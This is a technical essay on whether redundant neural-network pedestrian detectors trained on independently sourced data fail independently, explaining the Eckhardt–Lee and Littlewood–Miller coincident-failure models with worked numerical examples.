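# Do models trained on independently sourced data fail independently? Input-difficulty models of coincident failure

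## Redundant learned components and the assumption that they fail independently

Redundancy means giving one task to two or more components so that the system still works when one fails. Engineers have long protected aircraft, railway signals and nuclear reactors this way, and they now do the same with components that learn their behavior from data. A spare component helps only if it works when the other fails. Safety arguments often assume that it will because separate teams built the two. For learned components, the usual assumption is that two models trained on separately collected and labeled examples should rarely fail together.

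Suppose a car that must brake for people in its path has two pedestrian detectors, both neural networks, from different suppliers. Each supplier recorded its own driving footage, hired its own people to mark the pedestrians in it, and trained a network on the result. The suppliers exchanged nothing. The car brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian. Reliability engineers call each detector a channel, meaning one of the redundant components that perform the same task in a system. Together the two channels form a 1-out-of-2 system, which fails only when both channels fail. Some nuclear plants have the same arrangement. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) analyzes protection systems in which two programs read the plant's sensors and either one can order a shutdown.

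A car that brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian inherits the false alarms of both. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, sets false alarms aside for a plant protection system, where a needless shutdown does little harm compared with a missed one. Braking hard on a motorway when no one is there is more harmful, and a real car maker would have to count both kinds of error. Here, however, "failure" means missing a pedestrian, because that is the error this type of redundancy exists to prevent.

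### Demands, failures and independence

A demand is one input or situation that the system must handle correctly. For the two detectors, a demand is one encounter with a pedestrian, from when the person comes into view to the last moment when braking would help. A single video frame would be a poor unit because neighboring frames are almost identical. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that frames recorded less than a meter apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten meters.

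The demand profile is the probability with which each demand occurs in operation. A car in Helsinki meets more pedestrians in snow and winter darkness than the same car in Lisbon, so the two cars have different demand profiles. A version is one program or trained model produced by a development process. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a demand drawn from the demand profile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, picture this as the total probability, under the demand profile, of the version's failure set, which contains all the demands on which it fails. The probability of failure on demand can therefore rise or fall when the car moves to another city, even though the network is unchanged.

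With two channels there are two failure sets, and the system fails on the demands that lie in both. The probability of that overlap is the joint failure probability: the chance that both channels fail on the same randomly drawn demand. Failure independence is the condition

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails).

Gottschalk and colleagues state the independence condition for neural networks, where a network fails on an input if its output differs from the correct label. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do. If the detectors fail independently, the car misses one pedestrian in 1,000,000.

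The two individual figures do not imply this result. The joint failure probability is zero if the failure sets have no demand in common, and one in 1,000 if they coincide, in which case the second detector adds nothing. Salako sees no obvious reason for the overlap to be exactly the size that independence requires, and thinks it would be extraordinary for a pair of versions to meet that requirement under every possible demand profile.

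Another way to write the joint failure probability shows how much hangs on the overlap. It equals the chance that A fails, multiplied by the chance that B fails on a demand that A has failed on. Independence means that news of A's failure leaves the estimate for B at one in 1,000. If B instead misses one in ten of the pedestrians that A misses, the car misses one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the claimed rate. The failure correlation, ρ, expresses the same dependence on a fixed scale. It is the Pearson correlation between the two channels' failure indicators, where an indicator is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Writing p for the failure probability that the two channels have in common,

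joint failure probability = p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

If two channels each fail on one in 1,000 demands, a correlation of only 0.01 between their failures gives about 11 joint failures per million demands, compared with one under independence. For channels this reliable, a correlation that would be considered negligible in most fields accounts for most of the joint failures.

### What independence would buy

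Failure independence is at least as attractive for testing as for performance. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 consecutive failure-free demands to have 99% confidence that a component fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. For one failure in 10,000 demands, the number is 46,000. The software of the primary protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor completed a test of this length. For one in a million, it is about 4.6 million. If the tester could assume that two channels fail independently, they could instead show that each fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and multiply the two rates to get one in a million. This takes roughly 5,300 failure-free demands per channel for the same overall confidence. The extra 700 allow for the chance that either test result is misleading.

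The gap is wider still for cars. Gottschalk and colleagues use German road deaths in 2019 to set a human benchmark of at least 250 million kilometers per fatal accident. Directly testing whether an automated car's perception meets a target well above human performance would take 1.5 trillion labeled frames, even on their most lenient assumptions. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, the labeling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's 2019 gross domestic product. Two independent channels, either of which could trigger the detection of a road user alone, would cut the data requirement by a factor of roughly 28,700. The labeling would then cost some 40 million euros, which a car maker could pay. This saving depends on the product rule, without which the cheaper tests show only that each channel is fairly good.

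*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes redundant AI modules, including copies of one network architecture trained on different subsets of data, and says that ensembles of networks combine models that "make independent errors". Other work treats independent failure as an unsettled question. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) introduces metrics for the reliability of systems that run several object detectors side by side. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, identifies failure correlation as the key factor in how much diverse components help, and describes using layered defenses with learned components as an open challenge.

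### Why these failures are systematic

The product rule suits physical parts that fail through wear. Two pumps of the same make seldom break in the same minute, because chance differences in corrosion and fatigue wear them out at different times. By contrast, a program that fails on an input because of a design fault will fail on it again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, until someone removes the fault. Reliability engineers call such failures systematic. Running two identical copies of a program offers no protection against them, since any input that makes one copy fail makes the other fail too.

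Like a program, a trained network gives the same answer for the same image each time, because the supplier freezes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, after training sets them. But many detectors carry some memory from one frame to the next, so the same image can yield different answers after different histories. Salako's remedy for programs with memory also works here. It counts the history, or the internal state it leaves behind, as part of the demand, so each version either always fails or always succeeds on a given demand.

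Even though each version has a fixed failure set, chance determines which demand arrives next and which version the development process produces. The demand profile describes the first uncertainty. The second arises because, if supplier A had started its project again, its drivers would have passed different people on different days, different annotators would have been on shift, and training would have begun from different random weights, producing a different network with a different failure set. Salako therefore models development as a random draw from all the versions that the process could have produced. Eckhardt and Lee, who introduced this approach, defined the difficulty of a demand as the probability that a version drawn in this way fails on it.

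Because of the two kinds of chance, "A and B fail together with probability one in a million" can mean two things. It can describe the two detectors in the car, whose overlap has a definite size that no one can measure exactly, or the average over all the pairs that the two suppliers might have delivered. The claim that separate sourcing produces separate failures is about a way of building detectors, and so about the average. A particular pair may do much better or much worse.

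### Where sourcing is separate and where it is shared

In conventional software, a written specification states what each component must do. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is a set of training examples. Mistakes in gathering those examples become mistakes in the detector. The report lists several sources of error, including gaps in the conditions covered, training that tends to favor common cases over rare ones, and annotators who omit a box around an object, place it badly or label it incorrectly. Accidental patterns in the examples can also cause errors, as in one system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

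Independent sourcing means collecting and labeling each channel's training data separately, with no exchange between the two efforts. This involves many decisions, and two suppliers who never communicate can still make some of them similarly. The last column of the table gives plausible examples.

| Step | What the supplier settles | How two suppliers may come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, in which conditions | The car maker sends both the same document |
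| Places and conditions | Cities, road types, seasons, hours, weather | Both record mostly by day in dry weather, when recording is easy |
| Sensors | Camera model and mounting, any laser or thermal sensor | Both use the camera that the car will carry |
| Sampling | Which recorded frames go on to labeling | Both keep frames in which an older detector reported something |
| Labeling guideline | How to box cyclists, wheelchair users, half-hidden figures | Both adapt the rules of one public dataset |
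| Annotators | Who draws the boxes | Both hire the same contractor |
| Adjudication | Who resolves disagreements between annotators, and how | Both drop the cases on which annotators disagree |
| Pretrained weights | The network's starting point, learned earlier from other data | Both download the same public model |

A common influence is anything that affects how both channels are made, such as a shared labeling guideline or pretrained model. Salako's examples from software projects are developers who had the same education or use the same reference books, and managers who send every team the same corrections to the specification. Some common influence is unavoidable because the two detectors have to do the same job.

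Strict isolation also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps guard against errors in the requirements. Similarly, if detector supplier B notices that the car maker's requirement omits people in wheelchairs, a strict ban on exchange prevents it from warning supplier A.

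### Natural and forced diversity

When a car maker only keeps its suppliers apart, it relies on natural diversity, the differences that arise by chance between versions built separately by the same kind of process. For example, A's drivers may happen to work near a school and B's near a harbor. Forced diversity comes from requiring the channels to be built or trained in different ways. The car maker could order A to collect data at night and B by day, equip them with different sensors, or give their annotators different instructions. Littlewood and Strigini call these choices diversity-seeking decisions, a term they coined to distinguish a manager's decision from its effect. Such a decision makes the two development processes differ, in the hope that the versions will then differ, that their faults will differ, and finally that they will fail on different demands. Only the last difference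 protects anyone, and two networks with different architectures and training sets can still both miss a man in a dark coat at dusk.

Much of the confusion in this field comes from people applying the word "independent" to both development and failure. Forced diversity makes development less independent. If A must collect data at night because B collects by day, anyone who knows B's instructions can infer A's. The car maker has deliberately made one effort depend on the other, in the hope that their failures will coincide less often.

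Separate data could do much to make the detectors fail independently. Teams of programmers who work from one specification inherit its errors, whereas each supplier here writes much of its own specification through its examples. So although Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, their finding does not settle the matter for trained models. However, both suppliers film the same kind of world. A figure in dark clothing on an unlit road gives any camera little signal, and tired annotators in two cities may overlook the same half-hidden child. The car maker's safety argument depends on whether such shared obstacles outweigh the separation. It needs to know whether it may multiply the detectors' failure probabilities and, if not, whether it can close or narrow the gap from independence by dictating differences in what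 the suppliers collect and how they label it.

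## The Eckhardt–Lee model: why separately built versions fail together

In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that, under their assumptions, two programs written by teams with no contact fail together more often than the product rule predicts. The only exception is when every demand is equally difficult. The proof takes a few lines of probability and uses nothing specific to code, so it also applies to trained models, as long as one can say what it means to draw a model at random.

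### The difficulty of a demand

The model starts from a hypothetical record of which versions fail on which demands. The score function, ω(π, x), equals 1 if version π fails on demand x and 0 if it succeeds. No one could write out this record for a real system, because it would cover every version a team might have produced and every demand a version might meet, but the argument only requires that the record exist.

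There are two ways to average the scores. Averaging one version's scores over the demand profile gives that version's probability of failure on demand. Averaging the scores on one demand over all the versions, with each version weighted by the chance P(π) that the process produces it, gives the difficulty function:

θ(x) = sum over all versions π of P(π) × ω(π, x).

Eckhardt and Lee called this quantity the intensity of coincident errors. Littlewood and Miller gave it its present name in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They also pointed out that the choice of a demand and the choice of a version play exactly parallel roles in the model.

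Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the definition with an invented process that can produce only four programs, for a system that can face only five demands. In the table, 1 means failure.

| | Chance of producing it | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand profile | | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
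| Program 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty θ(x) | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Demand x4 has a difficulty of 0.7 because programs 1, 2 and 3 fail on it, and the development process has a 70% chance of producing one of them. Each program's score on x4 is fixed, so the 0.7 comes only from the chances of producing each program. Those chances depend on the development process, so a different process would give the same demands different difficulties. Salako lists several things that can make a demand difficult in this sense, including an ambiguous specification, a misleading tool, an inexperienced team and a problem that is hard to think through.

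### From one demand to a random one

When two teams each build a version by the same process, Eckhardt and Lee treat the versions as two independent random draws from one population. According to Salako, this requires the teams to be so isolated that an observer inside one could not tell, from anything that happens there, whether the other exists.

On a fixed demand x, each version fails with probability θ(x). Because the versions are drawn independently, both fail with probability θ(x)². On x4 that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. So the two versions fail independently on any fixed demand.

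In operation, however, chance also picks the demand. Writing X for the random demand, and E for an average over the demand profile, the joint failure probability is

E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The equation is the definition of variance, rearranged. E[θ(X)] is the failure probability of a version drawn at random, which was p in the formula for failure correlation. Its square is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The remaining term is the variance of the difficulty over the demand profile. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if difficulty is the same on every demand, apart from demands that never occur. Eckhardt and Lee thought constant difficulty unlikely in most applications.

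The dependence comes from what a failure reveals about the demand. If channel A has just failed, the demand is probably one of the difficult ones, and that raises the estimate for B even though nothing has passed between the two. Dividing the joint failure probability by p gives the chance that B fails on a demand that A has failed on:

P(B fails, given that A fails) = p + Var(θ(X)) / p.

Comparing the two formulas for joint failure also shows that the failure correlation of the average pair is ρ = Var(θ(X)) / (p(1 − p)).

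Eckhardt and Lee compare the versions to two similar coins, each of which shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both tosses. Each coin then shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability ½(0.4²) + ½(0.6²) = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The probability is higher because both tosses share a condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

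Versions fail dependently when difficulty varies across demands, whatever its average level. If a very poor process produced versions that each had a 0.4 probability of failing on any given demand, two of them would fail together 16% of the time, as the product rule predicts. Very reliable versions can still be strongly dependent, so Eckhardt and Lee warn against reading a low level of difficulty as a sign of independence.

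### How large the excess can be

Suppose a process for building pedestrian detectors has a difficulty of 0.001 on 99% of encounters and 0.4 on the remaining 1%, which might involve people in dark clothes on unlit roads. A detector built this way then misses, on average, 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.00499 of pedestrians, or about one in 200. The table compares the miss rates predicted by independence and by the model for a car that misses a pedestrian only if all its detectors do.

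| Channels | If failures were independent | Eckhardt–Lee model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00499 | 0.00499 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.000025 | 0.0016 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.00000012 | 0.00064 | about 5,200 |

The second detector cuts the misses by a factor of about three, while the product rule predicts a factor of 200. The difficult 1% of encounters accounts for 80% of a single detector's misses, and each detector has a 40% chance of failing on a difficult encounter. When A misses someone, B therefore has about a 32% chance of missing the same person. With a third detector, the chance that all three fail on a demand x is θ(x)³, and the misses fall by only a further factor of 2.5. Once two detectors have failed, the encounter is almost certainly difficult, so the third has about a 40% chance of failing as well. The car would need seven detectors to reach the miss rate that the product rule predicts for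 two.

In a simpler case, failures occur only within a share w of demands, all with the same difficulty c. Then p = wc and the joint failure probability is wc², which is 1/w times the independence figure of w²c², so the excess depends only on w. If only one encounter in 100 can cause a failure, two detectors fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, whether the difficulty of those encounters is 0.4 or 0.004. Adding the second channel multiplies the failure probability by c, so its benefit does depend on difficulty. In the pedestrian example the factor is 64 rather than 100 because a fifth of a single detector's misses are scattered over the easy encounters.

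Variation in difficulty among the difficult demands raises the factor further. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical distribution that they thought reasonable for real software. About 99% of demands caused no failures in any version, and no demand had a difficulty above 0.10. A random version had a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000. In a 1-out-of-2 system, versions from this population would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. The memorandum itself studied systems that follow the majority of their versions. With five versions, majority voting lowered the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, while the independence formula predicts more than five. Getting below one failure in a billion demands took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence. Redundancy can therefore fall far short of the independence prediction even when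 no demand defeats most versions.

If more than half the population of versions fails on some demand, adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely on that demand. Eckhardt and Lee give examples in which reliability gets worse beyond a certain number of versions. This cannot happen to a 1-out-of-2 system judged only on missed pedestrians, because a second detector never turns a detection into a miss. A car maker that used voting to suppress false alarms would have to consider this risk.

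### The average pair and the pair in the car

These results are all averages over possible pairs. In the example with four programs, a random program fails on 0.0058 of demands and a random pair fails together on 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.0000336 expected under independence. Hardly any pair behaves like the average. In 42% of pairs, program 4 is matched with one of the others, and the two never fail together. In another 46%, both programs fail on exactly the same demands, so the second adds no protection. The remaining 12% share a single failing demand.

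Eckhardt and Lee also note that two particular versions with no common failures may come from a population in which failures are independent on average, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased. Likewise, one lucky pair of detectors does not show the car maker that separate sourcing produces independent failures. The model also does not show that the particular pair in the car will fail together, so that pair has to be judged by its own testing.

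### What it means to draw a trained model

Salako models development as a chain of activities with uncertain outcomes, where each outcome changes the odds for the next, and averages over the whole chain. For a trained detector, the chain starts with the footage and its labels, continues with the random seed that fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, and ends with the choice of a checkpoint, one of the copies of the network saved during training. The difficulty of an encounter is the probability that a network produced this way misses the pedestrian. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) also applies the model to neural networks, treating a design methodology as a probability distribution over possible programs.

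If two suppliers follow the same recipe, their detectors are two draws from one distribution. The recipe covers the kinds of place they record in, the labeling rules, the network design and the method of choosing a checkpoint. The detectors may still differ a great deal. For example, if each supplier was equally likely to record in Porto or Lyon, the choice of city is part of the draw. Such differences are natural diversity, and θ(x) already averages over them. If a car maker instead orders supplier A to record by night and supplier B by day, there are two distributions and two difficulty functions, which the Littlewood–Miller model covers. If both suppliers download the same pretrained network, their draws are not independent, because the network is a common influence.

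Checkpoint selection resembles debugging. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Suppose both suppliers select checkpoints on validation footage with many ordinary encounters and few difficult ones, and that in the pedestrian example this lowers the difficulty of the easy encounters tenfold, to 0.0001, but leaves the difficult ones at 0.4. Each detector's failure probability then falls by about 18%. The joint failure probability stays at 0.0016, so its ratio to the probability expected under independence rises from 64 to 95.

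The model is easier to apply to trained networks than to programs, because θ(x) is easier to estimate. Littlewood and colleagues considered it practically impossible to estimate for new software, since many independent teams would have to write the same program. Training a network many times takes only computing. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) defined an image's consistency profile as the chance that a network trained on a random dataset of a given size, without that image, classifies it correctly. One minus this chance is θ(x) for image classifiers trained this way. To estimate it on the standard small-image collections, they trained 2,000 networks at each of several dataset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the available images, and tested each network on the images left out of its training set. For ImageNet,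 a much larger collection, they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets.

However, their estimates repeat only part of the draw, because every subset came from one collection with one set of labels. A second supplier would film different streets and hire different annotators, so estimating its difficulty function would also mean repeating the filming and labelling, which cost far more than computing.

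### Missing information and scarce data

Littlewood and colleagues explain the model with the intuition that most people find the same parts of a programming task hard. For trained models, the reason a demand is difficult determines whether more or different data would help.

In some encounters, the sensors do not receive the information a detector needs in time. A child stands behind a parked van, for example, and no camera on the car sees any part of her until it is too late to brake. If the requirement counts this as a failure, θ(x) is close to 1 for every detector that relies on those cameras, and no training set will lower it. If such encounters make up one in 10,000, two channels will fail together at least once in 10,000 encounters, and so would twenty. A claim of one in a million then cannot be supported, however good the detectors become on everything else. The requirement can instead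 exclude such encounters by not counting a child who appears too late to brake for as a demand on the detectors, and this change alone can lower the joint failure probability a hundredfold.

More data can make two detectors fail more alike when a shape by the roadside is visible but could be either a person or a bin. Each detector learns from its own footage that such shapes are usually bins, and the better it learns this, the more reliably it misses a person who looks like one. Jiang and colleagues observed something similar with the images at the bottom of their ranking. These had a persistently low chance of correct classification, sometimes below random guessing, even when networks trained on 90% of the data. Many were ambiguous, and a larger training set pulled the networks further toward the wrong answer. For demands of this kind, θ(x) moves toward 1 as each supplier collects more data,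 even if the suppliers collect it separately.

Scarce data causes a different kind of difficulty. A camera can clearly see a person on a hand-pedaled tricycle, but a supplier may have recorded nobody like that. As a crude model, suppose that one pedestrian in 100,000 is a tricycle rider, and that a detector recognizes tricycle riders if its training set contains at least one. A supplier who records 100,000 random encounters has a 37% chance of collecting none, so the difficulty is 0.37. Two such suppliers both collect none 13.5% of the time. If each records ten times as many encounters, the difficulty falls to about 0.00005, and their detectors almost never fail together on tricycle riders.

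Separate collection helps with rare cases, but pooling would too. A single detector trained on all 200,000 of the suppliers' encounters would have had the same 13.5% chance of training without a tricycle rider. If a detector needs several examples, pooling does better than separation, because two datasets that each contain too few may together contain enough. Real training doesn't have such a sharp threshold, and pooling exposes both channels to the same labeling mistakes. Still, when difficulty comes from scarcity, a second dataset may help largely because it adds more data.

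A failure rate at one dataset size is not enough to tell the two causes apart. In the consistency profiles, networks classify typical images correctly even after training on small samples, while other images need more examples. The images that networks persistently misclassified included ambiguous and mislabeled ones, but also unusual forms such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle. People can recognize a fallen bottle, and a supplier who collected images of fallen bottles could presumably train a network to do so too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that inputs on which every model in a group failed did not appear inherently harder for people to classify. A high θ(x) may therefore reflect a weakness in how everyone currently builds models, which different data might fix. The Eckhardt–Lee model treats this case and the hidden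 child identically as long as both channels follow the same recipe.

### Changes in the demand profile

Moving the car to another city doesn't change how difficult each encounter is, but it changes how often each one occurs. If difficult encounters grow from 1% to 5% of the total in a darker city, the two-channel system misses 0.8% of pedestrians instead of 0.16%. The ratio of this joint failure rate to the rate expected under independence falls from 64 to 18, because each detector also fails much more often. A ratio or failure correlation measured in one city therefore cannot be used in a safety argument for another. A lower ratio also doesn't mean the system is safer, since joint failures rose fivefold here.

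Trained models introduce a link between rarity and difficulty that the 1985 model did not need to include. A programmer can handle a rare case by reading about it in the specification, but a supplier who records ordinary driving will have few examples of it. The rarest demands in operation are therefore often the most difficult. This concentrates failures in a small share of demands, which is where coincident failures most exceed the rate predicted by independence.

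### What counts as a correct answer

The score function assumes that someone can judge whether an output is right. Salako judges correctness by what the system must actually do, not by a written specification. Tests of trained detectors usually rely on labels instead, which can make joint failures look rarer or more common than they are. If the test annotators follow the same rules as both suppliers, and those rules leave out people sitting on the ground, the test counts a miss by both detectors as two successes. A wrong test label has the opposite effect, making two correct detectors appear to fail together. With one wrong label per 1,000 test images, two perfect detectors would show a joint failure rate of one in 1,000. The mislabeled images among the persistent failures that Jiang and colleagues found suggest that some of the difficulty they measured comes from wrong labels.

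### The model as a cautious assumption

Two real suppliers never follow exactly the same recipe, so strictly speaking the model never applies. Salako nevertheless recommends it to an assessor who wants to err on the side of caution, since no obvious method exists for measuring how far two processes are from being identical. The reasoning rests on an inequality. Let θA and θB be the difficulty functions of two recipes. Because the square of θA − θB is never negative,

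E[θA(X) θB(X)] ≤ ½ (E[θA(X)²] + E[θB(X)²]).

So a pair with one detector from each recipe fails together, on average, no more often than the mean of the rates for two A detectors and two B detectors. If two A detectors would fail together on 0.1% of encounters and two B detectors on 0.2%, the mixed pair would fail together on at most 0.15%. An assessor who uses this mean understates the benefit of combining different recipes but does not overstate the system's reliability. The mixed pair may still fail together more often than two detectors from the better recipe.

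The caution covers only differences between recipes. The model still assumes that the suppliers work in isolation, and a shared pretrained network or contractor can push the joint failure probability above anything calculated from independent draws. Even if the suppliers are isolated, that assumption alone doesn't determine the joint failure probability. If the assessor knows only that each channel fails on one in 1,000 demands, the model allows any joint failure probability from one in a million, when every demand is equally difficult, to one in 1,000, when every version fails on the same demands. Narrowing that range requires evidence about how difficulty varies across the demands the car will meet.

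## The Littlewood–Miller model: what forced diversity has to achieve

Two detectors built by one recipe fail together so often because the same encounters are difficult for both. If a car maker orders supplier A to film into low sun and supplier B to film at night, their detectors may fail on different encounters. Littlewood and Miller extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to this situation in 1989. They call the set of constraints imposed on a supplier a methodology. The probability of producing any given version depends on the methodology, so each methodology has its own difficulty function, θA(x) for A and θB(x) for B.

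### From one difficulty function to two

The suppliers still work in isolation, so on any fixed encounter x the two detectors fail independently, and both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over the demand profile gives

P(A and B both fail) = E[θA(X) θB(X)] = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)).

The product is the probability that both models fail if their failures are independent. The covariance is the average, over encounters, of θA's deviation from its mean times θB's deviation from its mean. It is positive when encounters that are unusually difficult for A tend to be unusually difficult for B too. If the recipes are the same, it becomes the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula.

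Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the two channels fail together less often than independence predicts. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, describe the extreme case, where at least one of the two difficulties is zero on every demand and the channels never fail together, however often each fails alone.

Dividing the formula by E[θA(X)] gives the chance that B fails on a demand that A has failed on:

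P(B fails, given that A fails) = E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)) / E[θA(X)].

So the pair fails together less often than it would under independence only if B is more reliable on the demands where A fails than it is on average. Being more reliable than A on those demands is not enough.

### Different difficulties are not enough

Littlewood and Miller claimed only that better-than-independent failure was "theoretically possible". Later accounts sometimes present this possibility as a prediction. According to *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, if two methodologies produce different difficulty functions, their failures "will be negatively correlated", because the covariance can be negative. But a covariance that can be negative shows only that the failures may be negatively correlated. Salako and Strigini point out that the Littlewood–Miller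 assumptions hold for any two isolated teams, because two real development processes always differ somewhat. They add that this alone gives no reason to expect an especially low joint failure probability.

The invented numbers below show how different the difficulties have to be. Suppose that night and low sun each account for 0.5% of encounters with pedestrians. Detector A, trained on footage shot into low sun, is weak at night, and detector B, trained on footage shot at night, is weak in low sun. Both have a difficulty of 0.001 on ordinary encounters. The table compares three versions of this pair. In the third, a further 0.1% of encounters involve pedestrians half hidden by parked vans, whom each detector misses with probability 0.4.

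| Pair of detectors | Difficulty in the weak condition | Difficulty in the strong condition | Misses per channel, per million | Joint misses per million | Joint misses if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial specialists | 0.75 | 0.05 | 4,990 | 376 | 25 | 15 |
| Sharp specialists | 0.8 | 0.001 | 4,995 | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| Sharp specialists, with half-hidden pedestrians | 0.8 | 0.001 | 5,394 | 169 | 29 | 5.8 |

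The partial specialists have very different difficulty functions. At night A is fifteen times as likely as B to miss a pedestrian, and in low sun the reverse holds. They still fail together fifteen times as often as independence predicts. B misses 5% of pedestrians at night, compared with A's 75%, but that is ten times its overall rate of 0.5%. When A misses someone, the chance that B also misses them rises from 0.5% to 7.5%.

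Forcing diversity has nevertheless helped this pair. Two detectors built by A's recipe would both miss the same 2,826 pedestrians per million, and so would two built by B's. Using one detector from each recipe cuts that number by a factor of more than seven. A car maker could reasonably pay for that improvement, but it could not multiply the two detectors' failure probabilities in its safety argument.

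The sharp specialists do fail together less often than independent detectors would, because B handles night encounters as well as ordinary ones. With the other numbers held fixed, the pair matches independence when the difficulty in the strong condition is about 0.003. To do at least that well, B must miss no more than about three in 1,000 pedestrians at night while A misses four in five, and few engineers would plan for a detector as lopsided as A.

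Half-hidden pedestrians then undo the gain from sharp specialization. They make up one encounter in 1,000 but cause 160 of the 169 joint misses. Even if they were ten times rarer, at one encounter in 10,000, the pair would still miss together about as often as if its failures were independent.

The same arithmetic applies to any difficulty that both channels share. A fraction w of demands with difficulty c adds wc² to the joint failure probability, which under independence totals only p². If each channel misses one pedestrian in 200, demands with a shared difficulty of 0.4 account for that whole total once they make up one in 6,400 demands. If each channel misses one in 1,000, they do so at one in 160,000. A safety argument that relies on the product rule for very reliable channels therefore requires the two recipes to have almost no difficult demands in common.

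Filming the training data in different conditions does not help with pedestrians whom no camera on the car can see properly. To make the channels less likely to fail together on those pedestrians, the car maker would have to vary what the detectors receive, for example by giving one of them a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

### Specialists or generalists

A negative covariance shows that a pair fails together less often than independence would predict from its own channels' failure rates, which is a poor measure of how safe the pair is. Suppose that both suppliers film in both conditions and both reach a difficulty of 0.05 in each. Both detectors then miss the same pedestrian in 26 cases per million, one-fourteenth as many as with the partial specialists. Yet this pair fails together about twelve times as often as independence predicts, because each channel alone now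 misses far fewer people. An assessor who ranked designs by failure correlation could easily choose the less safe one.

Specialization makes sense when each supplier can afford only a limited amount of footage. If a supplier spreads its budget over night and low sun, it reaches an intermediate difficulty d in both conditions, and two such generalists fail together on d² of the difficult encounters. For two specialists, that fraction is the product of their weak and strong difficulties. The specialists therefore fail together less often only if d is larger than the square root of that product, which is 0.19 for the partial specialists and 0.028 for the sharp ones. A car maker can estimate both values before giving suppliers any orders, by training trial networks on divided and undivided footage.

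### When forcing diversity is safe, and when it hurts

Even without estimates of difficulty, the car maker knows from the inequality derived earlier that AB, the average joint failure probability of a mixed pair, is at most the average of AA and BB, the corresponding averages for pairs built by a single recipe. If AA and BB are equal, AB cannot exceed either, so forcing diversity cannot make the average pair worse. Littlewood and Miller proved this for equal AA and BB, and Salako and Strigini showed that it still holds when the two developments share influences.

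Salako describes two kinds of assessor who can use this result without knowing any of the three numbers. One would accept either recipe for both channels because the recipes' advantages balance, for example when one is more reliable but costs more. The other suspects that one recipe is better but has no evidence about which. Both would in effect pick a recipe at random and use it for both channels, which gives an expected joint failure probability of ½(AA + BB). Mixing the recipes does at least as well, as long as it costs no more.

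The result gives no guarantee to a car maker that already knows one supplier is better. Suppose every encounter has a difficulty of 0.01 for A's detectors and 0.05 for B's.

| Pair | Joint failure probability | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Two A detectors | 0.0001 | 1 |
| One of each | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Two B detectors | 0.0025 | 1 |

In all three pairs, the detectors fail independently, because difficulty does not vary across encounters. The two detectors in the mixed pair still fail together five times as often as two A detectors. Salako gives the general condition: if A's recipe is at least as good as B's on every demand, then AA ≤ AB ≤ BB. A car maker that hires a weaker supplier only for diversity can easily end up in this situation. The guarantee that AB is at most the average of AA and BB does not prevent this, since that average is 0.0013, well above AB.

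A supplier that is worse overall can still be the better partner. A from the sharp specialists misses 80% of pedestrians at night. A new detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in every condition misses four times as many overall as A does. But A and the new detector would together miss only 100 pedestrians per million, compared with about 3,200 for two A detectors, because the new detector still finds 98% of the pedestrians A misses at night.

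A partner for A should have a low failure rate on the demands where A fails, and its average failure rate over a whole test set can give no indication of this. The example also shows that if B's difficulty is the same on every demand, the covariance is zero and failures are independent, however much A's difficulty varies.

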